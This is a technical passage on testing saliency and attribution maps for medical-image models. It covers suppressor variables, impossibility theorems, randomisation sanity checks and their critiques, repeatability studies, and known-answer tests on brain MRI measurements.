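Unstable maps can still be right, however. The ECG study trained networks on the same data with different random seeds. All performed well, but the correlation between their maps was only 0.52. If the networks learned to use different parts of the heartbeat, their maps can differ while each is faithful to its own network. But a cardiologist who wants to know which part of the heartbeat reveals the disease would learn little from any one map.

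### A useful feature that carries no information

A faithful map can mark a feature that has no association with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) shows how. Suppose that a disease is linked to blood pressure but is equally common at every age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the same reading means something different at 30 and at 80. A good model therefore uses age to correct the reading, even though age alone doesn't help predict the disease. Age is then a *suppressor variable*, a feature that carries no information about the target by itself but helps a model remove noise from features that do.

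Their worked example has two features. To make it concrete, picture two spots on a scan. The disease affects only the first spot, and the two spots share some of the scanner's noise:

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2$$

The diagnosis $Y$ is +1 for ill and −1 for healthy, with equal probability. The noise terms $H_1$ and $H_2$ are independent of $Y$ and normally distributed with mean zero, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$. The second spot therefore contains only noise.

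Because the two noise terms are correlated, a model can use the second spot to estimate the noise in the first. The best estimate of $H_1$ is $(c s_1/s_2)X_2$, and the optimal linear model subtracts it:

$$f(X) \propto X_1 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}X_2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviations are 0.894 and 0.707, and the ratio of the weights is −1.012. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are $w_1 = 0.70$ and $w_2 = -0.71$, so the feature without any information gets the larger weight in absolute value.

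The model is right to use the second spot, even though that spot alone gives 50% correct diagnoses, no better than chance. Using it to estimate the noise in the first spot, and subtracting that estimate, cuts the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.288. This raises the share of correct diagnoses from 86.8% with the first spot alone to 96.9%.

Suppose an ill patient has noise of −1.2 in the first spot and −1.0 in the second, so the model receives $X_1 = -0.2$ and $X_2 = -1.0$. This patient would look healthy from the first spot alone, but the model outputs 0.57 and so correctly diagnoses the disease. The table shows how some common methods explain that output. One of them is SHAP, which takes the change in output when a feature's value becomes known and averages it over every order in which the features could be revealed.

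| Method | First spot | Second spot (pure noise) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Input times gradient; integrated gradients from zero; SHAP ignoring correlations | −0.14 | 0.71 |
| SHAP allowing for correlations | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Every method gives the larger absolute score to the spot that has nothing to do with the disease. The size of the gap is not very meaningful, because weights depend on units. If both features had a standard deviation of 1, the first spot would have the larger weight, in a ratio of 0.94 to 0.50. But no change of units would make the second spot's weight zero.

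A deletion test would not expose the problem. Setting $X_2$ to zero for this patient lowers the output from 0.57 to −0.14, which changes the diagnosis to healthy. The drop of 0.71 equals the score that input times gradient gave the second spot. Setting $X_1$ to zero raises the output by 0.14, again as the map predicts. A map that gave the second spot a score of zero would fail the test, because it would predict no change from deleting that spot.

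Over all patients, the formulas that Wilming and colleagues derive show that deleting the first spot raises the average squared error by 1.02, while deleting the second raises it by 0.25. The test therefore ranks the informative spot first, but it still confirms that the other one matters.

Haufe and colleagues want explanation methods to have the *statistical association property*, which requires every feature a method marks as important to be statistically associated with the target. A method can have this property and still miss associated features, so even a blank map satisfies it. They present the property as necessary but not sufficient.

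Some methods do meet it in this example. The Pattern method scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is exactly zero for the second spot because the subtraction removes it completely from the output. Calculating this covariance requires training data as well as the model.

However, this property can rule out features that predict a disease only in combination. Suppose a disease strikes everyone who carries exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, but together they determine it. A method that could mark only features individually associated with the disease would mark neither. This matters because finding unknown genetic interactions is one of the uses that Haufe and colleagues discuss. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the one-feature definition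 and the linear example are limitations, and that more complex settings need their own definitions of importance.

In medical images, the same pixel may show lung in one patient and rib in another, so testing pixels for association makes most sense when the scans are aligned to a common template.

### The case against maps for quality control and discovery

Haufe and colleagues argue from this example that common attribution methods cannot reliably serve the purposes people have for them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

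1. In quality control, people judge a model by whether the marked features make medical sense. A radiologist would trust a cancer diagnosis more if the map marked tissue that looks cancerous, and less if it marked something unrelated to cancer. In scientific discovery, people treat a marked feature as a possible new link with the disease.
2. Both uses assume that marked features are associated with the target.
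3. Suppressors have no such association, but the best possible model may need them.
4. Common methods mark suppressors. Besides the methods in the table, these include layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input) and counterfactual explanations (which look for a small change to the input that would change the output).
5. The map alone doesn't distinguish a suppressor from an informative feature. A doctor may therefore reject a sound model because it uses age, and a researcher may pursue a link that doesn't exist.

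They add that faithfulness tests can't repair this, because removing a suppressor really does make the model worse.

The argument is valid, and its fourth premise is proven for simple linear models. How much it matters in practice depends on how common strong suppressors are in medical data, and there is little evidence on that. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors occur widely. But an earlier study from the same group, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), says that their effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between fields.

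Saliency maps can still be useful for quality control. They gave DeGrave and colleagues good reason to suspect a real fault in the models, a reliance on laterality markers, but the researchers needed other evidence to confirm it. Swapping the markers showed that the networks responded to them, and comparing the two collections showed that the markers were associated with the label. Without that comparison, the researchers could not have ruled out that the marker was a suppressor. It could, for instance, have identified the scanner and so helped the network correct for the scanner's brightness.

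### What a developer needs to see

However, a developer may want to see every feature the model uses, including suppressors. Suppose the hospital in the two-spot example buys a scanner that is just as noisy, but whose noise in one spot is unrelated to its noise in the other. The model still subtracts 1.012 times the second spot, which now adds noise instead of removing it. Accuracy falls from 96.9% to 80.9%, below the 86.8% from using the first spot alone. A developer whose map showed only the first spot would have little reason to include this kind of scanner change in a robustness specification.

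Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs the full set of features the model uses, and that most current methods aim to provide it. A physician may instead want to know whether the model relies on confounded features with no biological relevance, and a regulator may want to know whether sex or race unduly affects its decisions. A list of used features wouldn't settle the regulator's question, because a model may use sex to discriminate or to correct a measurement that differs between men and women. Haufe and colleagues conclude that different users need different definitions of a correct explanation, and they outline a six-step process for developing methods, which begins with what users need to know.

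*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), by Chen and colleagues, reached a similar view about the two versions of SHAP in the table. They call the version that ignores correlations "true to the model" and the version that allows for them "true to the data", and argue that the right choice depends on the application. They thought that most applications call for being true to the model, however. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) criticises this preference for separating the model from its setting, which makes the model's effect on real populations harder to assess. In the two-spot example, the "true to the data" version still gives the pure noise a score of 0.37, so being true to the data does not guarantee the statistical association property.

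*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a study of heatmaps for breast MRI, defines faithfulness by the learned model and not by the task, so a map should accurately show what the model does even if the model is poor. By this standard a map that marks a suppressor is correct, whereas Haufe and colleagues would consider it misleading for most purposes.

This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that a faithful map reveals signs of disease. They point out that it can be clinically uninformative if the model relies on confounders. It seems best to reserve "faithful" for agreement with the model and to treat association as a separate requirement. Under these definitions, the COVID-19 maps that highlighted laterality markers were faithful maps of bad models, which is a more useful description than calling them wrong.

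### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even a developer who only cares about the model can't infer its behaviour directly from the scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) studies whether you can tell from a feature's score how the output would respond if that feature changed. An example is whether the predicted probability of disease would change if someone altered the watermark on an X-ray.

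Their main theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. Completeness, as before, means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- **About the feature and the baseline.** The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. A black image usually qualifies.
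- **About the possible models.** They include functions that behave in any way the user might ask about near the input and are piecewise linear further away. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

A model with one feature shows why the score can mislead. Let the input be $x = 1$ and the baseline 0. Completeness requires the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, regardless of the values in between. If $f$ rises from 0 to 1 by $x = 0.8$ and then stays flat, the score is 1, although small changes around the input have no effect. If $f$ instead drops from 0 to −1 by $x = 0.8$ and then climbs steeply through 0 at $x = 1$, the score is 0, although the output is very sensitive to small changes there. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, with many features too, a model exists for every combination of score and behaviour near the input.

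Now suppose that a user has a rule for deciding, from the scores alone, whether the output responds to the watermark. The rule's sensitivity is its probability of detecting a response when there is one. Its specificity is its probability of correctly finding no response. Both are worst-case figures over all the possible models. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

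If a rule is sure to detect at least 90% of responses, it also raises a false alarm at least 90% of the time for some models with no response, so a coin toss that ignores the scores does equally well.

Attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For a simple family of random curves, they proved that the score and the local slope have different signs at least a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but on images all the methods were about as good as guessing.

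The image result has limited bearing on medicine. The images were small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, and the tests changed one pixel at a time. Few people read a medical heatmap pixel by pixel, so the experiment doesn't show whether a highlighted region of a lung is informative.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete and does reveal whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes in the input. It also doesn't rule out testing sensitivity by changing the input and rerunning the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark over 90% of the time with no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. More efficient methods that cover parts of the image exist, but nobody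 had yet established mathematically when they are reliable.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) addresses the broader question of how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. It calls an explanation informative if the functions that remain possible form a less complex set than before. If a user knows only that the model is differentiable, a gradient at one input is not informative, because the function can do almost anything a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows that the model's gradients and curvature are small, or if the developer shows that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Stability therefore does more than reassure users, because a map that provably holds for nearby inputs contains information that a single map lacks.

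Both sets of results apply to scores for individual features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that such scores can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are, and that scoring groups of features together can avoid this problem.

### Choosing the test to fit the question

For the saturated curve described earlier, the gradient correctly gives the effect of a slight change, and integrated gradients correctly give the total change from the baseline. A test that rewards one answer must therefore penalise the other.

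The same is true of the two spots on the scan:

| Question | Spots that a correct map would mark | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does the model use? | Both | Change each input in realistic ways and measure the output |
| Where does the disease show on the scan? | The first only | Use data in which the informative features are known beforehand |
| Which input, if erased, would reverse this patient's diagnosis? | The second only | Erase each input in turn and rerun the model |

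Whether the second spot's score of 0.71 is an error depends on which of these questions is being asked. Using a deletion test implicitly chooses one, because it counts anything that affects the output as important, so the test can't show that a map is fit for finding signs of disease. A test based on association would wrongly penalise a map meant to help a developer find weaknesses in the model.

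Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline does not by itself answer any of the three questions. A radiologist would outline the first spot, so a map that marked only that spot would get a perfect score. But for the patient above, that map would leave out the only reason the model reached the right diagnosis.

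## Randomisation and repeatability tests

A tester who doesn't know what the correct attribution map looks like can still check two demands that are reasonable for almost any use. First, the map should change if the tester destroys what the model has learned. Second, it should stay much the same if the tester changes only what shouldn't matter, such as the random seed for training or a little noise in the scan. An edge detector, which outlines sharp transitions in an image, largely meets the second demand but fails the first because it doesn't use the model. A map of pure noise meets the first but fails the second because it changes every time it is generated.

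### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the first demand into two sanity tests, which a method must pass to be taken seriously. The weight test works as follows:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map for the same image again.
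3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. At each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

This is the cascading version. It took 17 steps on their largest network, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. They also randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

For the label test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can only do this by memorising them, so it does no better than guessing on new images. The tester then compares this network's attribution maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans whose diagnoses are assigned at random. If a map stays the same after this change, it can't have explained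 how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

They measured similarity in four ways. Two used the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how the two maps rank the pixels by score, once with the signs of the scores and once without. The third was structural similarity, and the fourth compared the directions of the edges in each map.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In the weight test, their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were randomised, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when signs were ignored, but it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when signs were included.

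Ignoring the signs of attributions can greatly raise the rank correlation between two maps. For example, if 80 of an image's 100 pixels are black (a value of zero), input times gradient gives those 80 a score of zero in each of two networks with unrelated weights. Without signs, the other 20 pixels rank above the black ones in both maps, so the rank correlation is about 0.98 even if the order within the 20 is random. With signs, each of the 20 is as likely to rank below the black pixels as above them, and the correlation averages zero.

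A heatmap of absolute values will show the shape of the organ regardless of what the network learned. The choice of measure affects other results too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the classification layer of a new image model and found that the rank correlation fell more steeply than the ordinary (Pearson) correlation.

### Objections to the weight test

Many researchers adopted the weight test, and some used it to rank or reject attribution methods. Critics then found several reasons why a good method might do badly on it.

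Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the result. The data Adebayo and colleagues used included MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The digit is the only thing in each image, so an untrained network may respond to it and produce a map that marks it. The correct map for the trained network also marks the digit, so the similarity between the two maps is not evidence against the method.

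To separate the two explanations, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's map. They cut off the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were cut. They added a rectangle or a circle to other digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. They also placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. In these tasks, guided backpropagation passed as clearly as the plain gradient, and both marked the right object.

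The evidence is mostly example images and covers only two methods, but a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. The objection seems particularly relevant to medicine, because many medical images, like those in MNIST, show little besides the object of interest. For example, a brain scan shows one object on a black background, and researchers often crop retinal photographs to the part they are interested in.

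*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a disagreement between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) did poorly in the weight randomisation test. But when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet images, these methods found the patches that mattered to the output better than gradients, input times gradient or integrated gradients did. Several of the researchers had helped invent LRP and so had a stake in the answer, but their arguments are mathematical and anyone can check them.

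One argument concerns noise. Structural similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If one map is random noise, the covariance is zero on average and the similarity is close to zero. A noisy method therefore gets an excellent score, whether or not it responds to the weights. Gradients of deep ReLU networks behave a lot like noise, which probably helped them in the original test.

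The other argument is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. Suppose the model is $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part with its learned weights and $g$ is the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the model respond to it, so a faithful map should score that pixel zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16, a standard image network, and randomised the rest. Grass and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant in the maps, while a golf ball and a flagstick stayed important.

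Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose a random unit receives two equally large groups of signals, one at least ten times as strong as the other. Binder and colleagues prove that when the strong group pushes the unit up, the chance that the weak group pushes it up even more is at most about 3%. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer in such a network, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with the originals, so an accurate map should stay similar too.

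So a lower similarity isn't always better. Binder and colleagues agree that a map should respond to the weights, but they recommend testing only whether randomisation affects the map, and advise against using the size of the change to rank methods that pass. This seems right, although it makes the test much less informative.

### Two revised versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test instead. Their first revision randomises the network from the bottom up, so no learned features remain below the random layers. It also averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which removes much of the noise that had favoured gradient methods. With this change, gradient methods did worse, and the largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.50 to 0.46 on one network and from 0.38 to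 0.34 on another.

The second revision doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures the entropy $\xi$ of each map, which is low if most pixels have similar scores and high if the scores spread evenly over their range. The result is the relative increase after randomising the whole network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{map after}) - \xi(\text{map before})}{\xi(\text{map before})}$$

Suppose the tester sorts the scores into four bins. In the trained network's map, one bin holds 85% of the pixels and the others 5% each, which gives an entropy of 0.59. In the random network's map, the bins are equally full and the entropy is 1.39, so $q$ is about 1.36.

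This version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. However, entropy ignores where the pixels are, so $q$ would be zero if randomisation only moved a bright spot from the left lung to the right. The version also sometimes ranked Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP below a map of random scores, though by small margins.

Hedström and colleagues then checked whether each test gave steady results under minor disturbances and different results under severe ones, with 1 as a perfect score. In all 16 combinations of network, data and methods, at least one of the revised versions scored higher than the original. But the best score was only 0.74, and many of the differences were small. Every attribution method in the study changed to some degree when the weights did, so all of them passed the yes-or-no test. That test therefore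 can't help choose between these methods, but it may still catch a faulty implementation or a new method that ignores the model.

### The tests on retinal photographs

In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023), Sigut, Fumero and colleagues ran both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests on networks that diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. They used 739 photographs of the back of the eye, 363 of them from eyes with glaucoma. They trained four types of network five times each, on different parts of the training data, and applied nine attribution methods to the resulting 20 models.

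The researchers compared the maps by region rather than pixel by pixel. They used the six standard sectors into which ophthalmologists divide the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and added the background as a seventh region. For each map, they kept only the pixels that scored at least 75% of the map's maximum and calculated the share in each region. This gave 1,036 numbers per model, seven for each of 148 test images. To measure how well two models' maps agreed, they calculated the rank correlation between the two lists of numbers.

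If maps are compared by sector instead of by pixel, a shift of a few pixels within a sector no longer counts as disagreement, and the sectors mean something to a doctor. But the 75% cutoff can make the result depend on very few pixels, particularly for a noisy map with one extreme value.

After the researchers randomised all the weights, the correlations with the original maps were at most about 0.25 in absolute value. They concluded that all nine methods passed, including guided backpropagation, which had failed the same test in 2018. The sectors, the cutoff or the different task could each explain the change, so a pass or fail applies only to the setup tested.

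For the label test, the researchers changed the labels of half the training images. With two classes, this makes the labels uninformative. Guided backpropagation and Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that uses masking instead of gradients, now did badly. Their median correlations were close to or above 0.50 on two of the four network types, and guided backpropagation reached 0.75 in some cases. The researchers dropped both methods from the rest of the study.

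That decision may have been too strict. The networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, presumably including those trained on wrong labels. If so, the good and bad networks shared many visual features before training on eye images. By Binder and colleagues' argument, faithful maps for the two should then be somewhat similar, and it is hard to say how much similarity should count as a failure.

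### Testing a model with a frozen encoder

The same problem is more serious for foundation models that combine a frozen encoder with a small trained classifier, or head. With a linear head, the output is $f(x) = \sum_j w_j\phi_j(x) + b$, where $\phi_j(x)$ are the numbers in the embedding and $w_j$ are the learned weights. The gradient for one pixel is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j w_j \frac{\partial \phi_j}{\partial x_i}$$

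The head determines the weights in this sum, but everything else comes from the encoder. A tester therefore has to decide which part to randomise:

| Part randomised | What stays intact | What a change in the map shows |
|---|---|---|
| The head | The whole encoder | The map depends on the task that the head learned |
| The encoder's last block | The earlier blocks and the head | The map depends on the encoder's final step of processing |
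| The whole encoder | The architecture and the head | The map depends on something that the encoder learned in pretraining |

The test in the first row matters most for a particular diagnosis, because only the head has learned that diagnosis. A method can fail this test and still pass the one in the last row. Attention rollout, for example, uses only the attention matrices inside the encoder, so if the tester replaces the weights of a pneumonia head with random numbers, the rollout map stays the same, with a correlation of 1.

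A linear head can memorise only a limited number of shuffled labels, which restricts the label test. With an embedding of 768 numbers and two classes, the limit is typically about 1,500 images. On a larger dataset, the tester can't reach the 95% training accuracy that Adebayo and colleagues required, and would have to shuffle the labels of a smaller sample.

In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, Valerio and Ticona (2026) ran the weight test on six frozen encoders with linear heads. The encoders came from general image models, not biomedical ones, but the arrangement is the same. They used Grad-CAM for the three convolutional encoders. For the three transformers, they multiplied the activations entering the last block by their gradients.

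They also measured reference values for high and low correlations, which most studies omit. For the high value, they trained 25 heads per encoder, split the heads into two halves and compared the maps from the two halves, which gave correlations between 0.950 and 0.983. For the low value, they compared each map with the map of a different image from the same class.

Randomising the head reduced the correlation with the original map to between 0.025 and 0.191. For two encoders, this was lower than the correlation between maps of different animals. Randomising only the last block reduced the correlation with the original map to between −0.070 and 0.105. These maps therefore depended on the trained model.

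The researchers also tried LeGrad, a method for transformers that combines gradients from the attention layers. After they randomised the last block, its maps still correlated with the originals at 0.938, 0.957 and 0.958 on the three transformers, although the predicted class had changed in 4, 6 and 8 of the 12 test images. The correlations fell only after the researchers randomised the whole encoder, when they ranged from −0.060 to 0.122.

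Valerio and Ticona concluded that LeGrad's maps didn't reflect the model's decision, and showed the other method's maps instead. Binder and colleagues' argument is a partial defence of LeGrad. The earlier blocks were intact and skip connections carry their output past the last block, so a faithful map should keep some similarity. But LeGrad's correlations were about as high as those between two sets of properly trained heads, which is hard to defend when up to two thirds of the predictions had changed. With only 12 images, the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast with the other method is very large.

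Testing only a fully random network would have missed this failure. A tester may also make the opposite mistake and expect a map to become meaningless as soon as the upper part of the model is random. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) kept a detector's trained image network and randomised the transformer above it. The maps became very noisy but still highlighted some relevant objects, as one would expect if the image network already responded to those objects.

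### Retraining, rescanning and small changes in the input

The other demand is that a map shouldn't change for irrelevant reasons. There are several ways to test this:

- **Retraining.** The tester trains the same type of network again with a different random start and compares the maps for the same image. Radiology researchers call this *repeatability*. If the second network has a different architecture, they call it *reproducibility*.
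- **Rescanning.** The same patient has two scans within a short time, so the disease can't have changed. The tester aligns the scans and compares the maps.
- **Small input changes.** The tester adds slight noise, changes the brightness or rotates the image. After a rotation, the map should rotate too, so the tester turns it back before comparing. For a model that also takes text, rewording the question is a similar test.

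In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun and colleagues evaluated eight attribution methods on two chest X-ray tasks, finding pneumonia and finding a collapsed lung. They tested repeatability by comparing the maps of two separately trained InceptionV3 networks, and reproducibility by comparing InceptionV3's maps with those of a different architecture, DenseNet121. They also tested whether the maps located the disease and responded to the model's weights.

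| Structural similarity between two InceptionV3 networks | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI (best method) | 0.643 | 0.836 |
| SmoothGrad (worst method) | 0.176 | 0.270 |

Each of the two columns shows results for one dataset, and the baseline is 0.5. In the dataset with the lower results, only XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM exceeded the baseline when the architecture stayed the same, and no method exceeded it when the architecture changed. In the other dataset, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI exceeded it in both comparisons.

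XRAI scores whole regions of an image, while SmoothGrad scores single pixels. This probably explains part of XRAI's lead, because two maps made of large smooth regions are more likely to look alike. Smoothness makes a method look better when its maps should agree and worse when they should differ, as in the weight test, while noise has the opposite effect.

The two results are therefore best read together. If a method's maps have a similarity of 0.80 after retraining and 0.75 after randomising the weights, nearly all of the agreement is unrelated to what the networks learned. Another method with 0.40 and 0.05 looks less repeatable, but more of its agreement comes from training. Comparing maps between different patients, as in the cattle study, is also useful because chest X-rays all have lungs in roughly the same place, so a method that marked the middle of every image would score well on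 repeatability.

The glaucoma results are discouraging by this standard. When Sigut and colleagues compared networks of the same type trained on different parts of the data, the median correlations for two of the four architectures were generally between 0 and 0.25, and correlations with random networks had also reached about 0.25. The other two architectures did better, with some correlations above 0.5. The average correlation between different architectures was around 0.125.

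These low figures don't prove that the maps were wrong. Sigut and colleagues point out that if several areas of an image contain the same information, equally good networks can use different areas, as the ECG networks may have done. They therefore warn against treating high agreement as a sign of a better method. Arun and colleagues had treated it that way.

A test that changes only the input avoids this difficulty because the network stays the same. Lago and colleagues' mammogram test was close to a controlled rescan because the breast and the lesion stayed identical, and the maps shifted with the radiation dose. Deliberate tampering can have much larger effects. Sarpong and Commey report that attackers can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the prediction.

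An unstable map can still be correct. For example, a model might output the size of the larger of two lesions, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$. If the lesions measure 1.00 and 0.99, the gradient gives the first a score of 1 and the second 0. If a second scan measures them as 0.99 and 1.00, the scores swap, but the output is still 1.00. Both maps accurately describe how the model responds to a small change, but seeing the highlight jump from one lesion to the other would confuse a radiologist. If the output had changed as well, the test would have found a robustness problem in the model, whatever the quality of the map.

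### Why a stable map can be wrong

In testing terms, repeatability is a kind of reliability, and reliability doesn't guarantee validity. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) makes this distinction about measures of map quality, but it applies equally to the maps themselves.

The weight test would catch a map that never changes, such as the same two ovals for every patient. It wouldn't catch every wrong map, even combined with the stability tests. If a method passes both, it would still pass with its maps flipped from left to right, because the flipped maps change just as much when the weights are random and stay just as similar after retraining or a little noise. Yet if the model uses a shadow in the left lung, the flipped map marks the right lung. A software error in the orientation of a scan could easily cause this.

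A map can also be stable and faithful while the model relies on a shortcut. Retraining on the same data doesn't remove the shortcut, so every new network may learn it and their maps may all agree. In the cattle study, Valerio and Ticona shrank each photograph to a 4 by 4 grid of coloured blocks, too coarse to show a blister or skin lump. A simple classifier still identified 65% of the foot-and-mouth cases. Its average accuracy over the three classes (healthy and the two diseases) was 52.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 90.6% for the best encoder. When they shuffled the training labels, accuracy fell to 37.4%, so most of the classifier's advantage over guessing came from the photographs rather than a fault in the procedure.

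Valerio and Ticona caution that this doesn't prove the encoders used the same clues. The foot-and-mouth pictures were often close-ups of mouths held open by gloved hands, and the disease causes blisters in the mouth. A stable map centred on the mouth could therefore come from a model that had found the blisters or from one that had only recognised a close-up.

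## Prediction tasks whose source in the data is known

The cattle maps are hard to judge because nobody knows which clue the models used. A known-answer test is meant to remove that doubt. Researchers choose a quantity that comes from one known part of the input, train a model to predict it, and check whether the attribution map highlights that part. They change only the prediction task, not the input. For example, a model might estimate the size of one brain structure from an ordinary MRI scan, and a high attribution score anywhere else in the brain would count as an error.

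Checking whether an attribution map marks the structure being measured is fair only if the model has to use that structure, and often it doesn't. People with big heads tend to have big brain structures, and ageing shrinks many structures at once while the ventricles grow. A network trained to predict the volume of the hippocampus, a small structure involved in memory, could therefore do fairly well by using the ventricles, which are much easier to see. A map that marked the ventricles would then be right. In a study that appeared in August 2025, Siegel and colleagues designed their prediction targets to prevent such shortcuts.

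### Correcting a brain measurement

They used MRI scans of 45,760 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study that also supplies thousands of ready-made measurements of each brain, called imaging-derived phenotypes. They chose ten of these, covering the brightness, volume, thickness or surface area of different structures, and corrected each one as follows:

1. Collect the other measurements of the same broad kind, either 99 from the deep structures or 444 from the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer). Leave out any that concern the target structure. For the left hippocampus, this excludes every measurement of the hippocampus on both sides.
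2. Run a principal component analysis on the collection. This replaces the measurements with a ranked list of components $P_1, P_2, \dots$, each a weighted mixture of them. The first few capture what most of the brain shares, such as overall size.
3. Predict the target measurement $y$ from the first $K$ components by linear regression.
4. Keep the part that the regression can't predict, called the residual:

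$$r = y - \Big(b_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k P_k\Big)$$

The residual $r$ is the corrected measurement, which the network has to predict from the scan. For the hippocampus, $r$ is roughly how much larger or smaller the hippocampus is than expected from the rest of that person's brain.

The researchers chose $K$ by raising it in steps, mapping which voxels correlated with the residual, and stopping when the map looked most concentrated on the target. They acknowledge that this is subjective. The brain stem needed 15 components, and the gyrus rectus, a fold at the base of the frontal lobe, needed 425, nearly as many as its collection could supply.

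To check the result, they set the target region to zero in every scan and trained new networks on the masked scans. If other parts of the brain still contained information about the answer, these networks should have learned to predict it.

| Corrected measurement | R², whole scan | R², region masked | Correlated voxels inside the region, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.74 | 0.00 | 15% → 100% |
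| Putamen, brightness | 0.74 | 0.00 | 16% → 97% |
| Caudate, volume | 0.88 | 0.03 | 14% → 99% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.72 | 0.04 | 11% → 90% |
| Lateral ventricle, volume | 0.71 | 0.00 | 42% → 97% |
| Brain stem, volume | 0.77 | 0.31 | 10% → 45% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.41 | 0.00 | 6% → 97% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.46 | 0.00 | 13% → 96% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.51 | 0.00 | 8% → 60% |
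| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.27 | 0.00 | 7% → 52% |

R², the share of the variation between people that the network explains, fell to about zero for nine of the ten measurements. For the brain stem, the masked network kept 40% of its R², so a map that marks something other than the brain stem for that target may well be correct.

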